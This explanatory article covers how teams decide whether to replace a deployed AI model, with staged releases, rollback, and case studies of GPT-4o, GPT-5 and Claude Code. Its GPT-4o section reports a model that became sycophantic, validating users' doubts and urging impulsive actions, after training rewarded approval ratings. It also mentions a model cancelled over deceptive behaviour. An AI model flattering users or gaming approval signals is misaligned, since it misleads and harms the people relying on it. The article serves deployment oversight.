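Any of these triggers would catch a candidate that makes disclosures at ten times the incumbent's rate. None would reliably catch one at three times that rate, which is about the point at which the company's decision flips if it counts one disclosure as heavily as 100 correct answers. The company could use a strict trigger and have someone investigate each disclosure before withdrawing the candidate for good.

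Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, adds that somebody must have explicit authority to stop the release. The candidate must also stay the same throughout the release, or the team will no longer be monitoring the version it tested. A team can limit the candidate's tools, data access and spending as well as its share of traffic. Splitting traffic may be enough for an agent that only summarises documents, but Lonkar suggests shadow running or human approval of each action for one that changes records.

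### Keeping the old version available

Going back often means restoring more than the model. A customer-service assistant also depends on its instructions, its search index and its connections to the account database, and an old model may not work with new versions of these. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* recommends rolling back the whole configuration as a unit. If the candidate has written to a customer's stored history, the team may also need a copy from before the release.

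Rollbacks can fail, so a team should rehearse them. In the robot experiment in *Governed Capability Evolution*, rollbacks under sensor noise succeeded only about 78% of the time. If rollback in the 12-month example were that unreliable, and a failure left the team with the worse system for the year, a full switch would be worth about 14.0 units instead of 16.4. OpenAI describes an outage of ChatGPT, its API and its coding tool in which the initial rollback restored service, but an undetected bug in the deployment system then undercut the rollback and customers were disrupted a second time.

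A company that rents its model can replace it in stages, or go back to it, only while the provider still offers it. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT subscribers 30 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3, but left its API unchanged. Thirty days would barely be enough time for a staged release that takes a month.

The provider may also change a model without changing its name. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) proposes that companies write down how the model must behave and block any update that doesn't meet those standards. Blocking works only if the provider lets the company stay on the old version. Otherwise, the company can at least run a fixed set of questions every week to detect whether the model has changed since it was tested.

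### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic, in ways that included validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late that night to limit the damage. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

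OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before release. Offline tests generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. They did not mention sycophancy, and no test before deployment measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the new version.

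OpenAI's written standard for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see OpenAI deploy a model whose goals so clearly differed from those the company wanted.

An expected loss based on the A/B test would have favoured the update even more clearly than the raw results did. The problem was the scale used to measure loss, because the test counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other signals, and the new training had rewarded the model for the same kind of rating. A model that learned to please people would therefore do well in both training and the test.

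A simulation by Lonkar shows how little a larger sample helps in such a case. The evaluator overrated every candidate by enough to make the harmful ones look acceptable. A rule that used the evaluator's scores uncorrected accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated series of ten, whether it had 5,000 observations per candidate or 80,000. A rule that corrected the scores against a more trustworthy evaluator accepted no harmful candidates. But when the sample used for the correction was unrepresentative, this second rule accepted harmful candidates every time.

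OpenAI could still have included the testers' doubts in the calculation. Suppose its managers had thought the testers had a one-in-five chance of being right. The update would then have been worse on average if the flaw was more than four times as large as the measured gain. Waiting a few weeks to find out would probably have done little harm, since this was a minor update to a model that people already liked.

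Reversing the update was technically easy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, and the reversal couldn't undo advice that some of them had already followed. A slower release would have exposed fewer people, but it might not have revealed the problem sooner, because the earlier small test with users hadn't revealed it.

After the rollback, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said it would block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the evidence was impressions and the A/B results looked good. This policy is closer to limiting a specific harm than to choosing between systems by expected loss.

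### GPT-4o and GPT-5

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and at the same time removed GPT-4o and several other models from the consumer product. Old conversations would reopen in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent, according to the release notes quoted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025). Developers could still use the old models through the API.

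Many users who had relied on GPT-4o for creative work, role-play and emotional conversation objected that GPT-5 was different in these areas. GPT-5 was also supposed to choose the right underlying model for each request, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted in a post quoted by Willison that this mechanism was broken for part of the first day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

Altman announced on 8 August that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was back by default for all paying users, and VentureBeat reported that he had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

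OpenAI finally retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with 15 days' notice, but let business customers keep using it in their own customised assistants until 3 April.

OpenAI (2026) says some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It says that after removing and restoring the model, the company learned more about how people used it, and that this shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. By January 2026, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, but in a service with hundreds of millions of users, that could still be several hundred thousand people.

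In its accounts, OpenAI reports no A/B results for the removal and no internal warning that it overrode. The reversal meant running an old model for another six months, which used scarce computing power. Altman limited another old model, GPT-4.5, to the most expensive individual plan for that reason.

An expected loss averaged over all users might well have supported the change, and making GPT-5 the default may have been right. But OpenAI also removed GPT-4o, which was a separate decision. Suppose 95% of users gain 2 units from the new model and 5% lose 10. Replacing the old model for everyone gains 1.4 units per user on average. Keeping it available to the 5% gains 1.9, so that option is better if keeping the old model costs less than half a unit per user. Calculating expected loss would have helped only if OpenAI had included this option and counted what users lose by switching.

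Keeping GPT-4o available was also risky. Shortly before the launch, OpenAI had acknowledged that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The people most attached to it may have included some it was harming, so their preference can't settle how much their loss should count.

### Claude Code in 2026

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models.

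| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Evidence before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, for faster answers | 4 March | 7 April | Slightly lower quality, much shorter waits |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | Passed code reviews and automated tests |
| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April | No decline in several weeks of internal tests |

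The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation. Its internal use and tests didn't reproduce the problems.

Anthropic had measured the effect of reducing the reasoning but misjudged how users would value answer quality relative to speed. Users said they would rather have better answers by default and choose speed for simple tasks. A calculation using the users' own weights might have prevented this mistake. Plotting the result over a range of weights would at least have shown how much depended on that judgement.

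Anthropic meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity, but a bug kept deleting it at every turn afterward, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. An expected loss calculated from the test results would not have reflected this problem, because the tests didn't cover the situation. Keeping a random group of users on the old configuration might have revealed it sooner, since normal variation would have affected both groups alike.

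The tests of the instruction to write less were too narrow. Anthropic later ran a broader set, in which one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models, and immediately removed the instruction. Calculating expected loss would have been useful if the team had run the broader tests first. Without them, it could only have widened its posterior to allow for abilities it hadn't tested.

Anthropic reversed each change easily once it had found it, but the reduced reasoning stayed in place for 34 days. Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers as compensation. It now plans to use gradual releases and a waiting period for any change that might reduce quality, and to test every change to the instructions more broadly.

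A developer can avoid having to reverse a deployment by not releasing the model. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI abandoned that model because it didn't meet safety standards. In that case, someone had measured the problem before the model reached users.

### A replacement record

A short written record makes it harder to change the standard after seeing the results. The team should fill in every row except the last before release. The entries below are for the company's candidate and use figures from the earlier examples.

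| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Systems and scale | Full configurations of both systems; correct answers, at $5 each |
| Weights and limits | Minor errors and refusals count as zero; at least a 90% probability of fewer than 3 disclosures in 10,000 answers |
| Prior | Flat for the lead; for disclosures, worth 10,000 answers at the incumbent's rate |
| Posterior | Lead of 2.0 points, standard deviation 3.38 including the gap between tests and use; 96% probability of meeting the disclosure limit |
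| Switching and reversal costs | $50,000 and $30,000; list any harm that going back can't undo |
| Expected loss over ten months, after the switching cost | About $45,000 for switching and $95,000 for keeping the incumbent, with no way back |
| Release stages | Two weeks of shadow running, 10% of customers for a month, then all but 5% for three months |
| Rollback trigger | Two disclosures in the 10% group; the manager on duty can stop the release at any time |
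| Review date and rule | End of the month at 10%; continue if the lead is above 0.9 points |
| Way back | Date of the last rehearsal; the provider's retirement date for the incumbent |
| Outcome | Lead in use, alerts, reasons for going back, and harm that remained |

The last row records how far the lead in use differed from the lead in testing, which the team can use as evidence when it sets its next prior.
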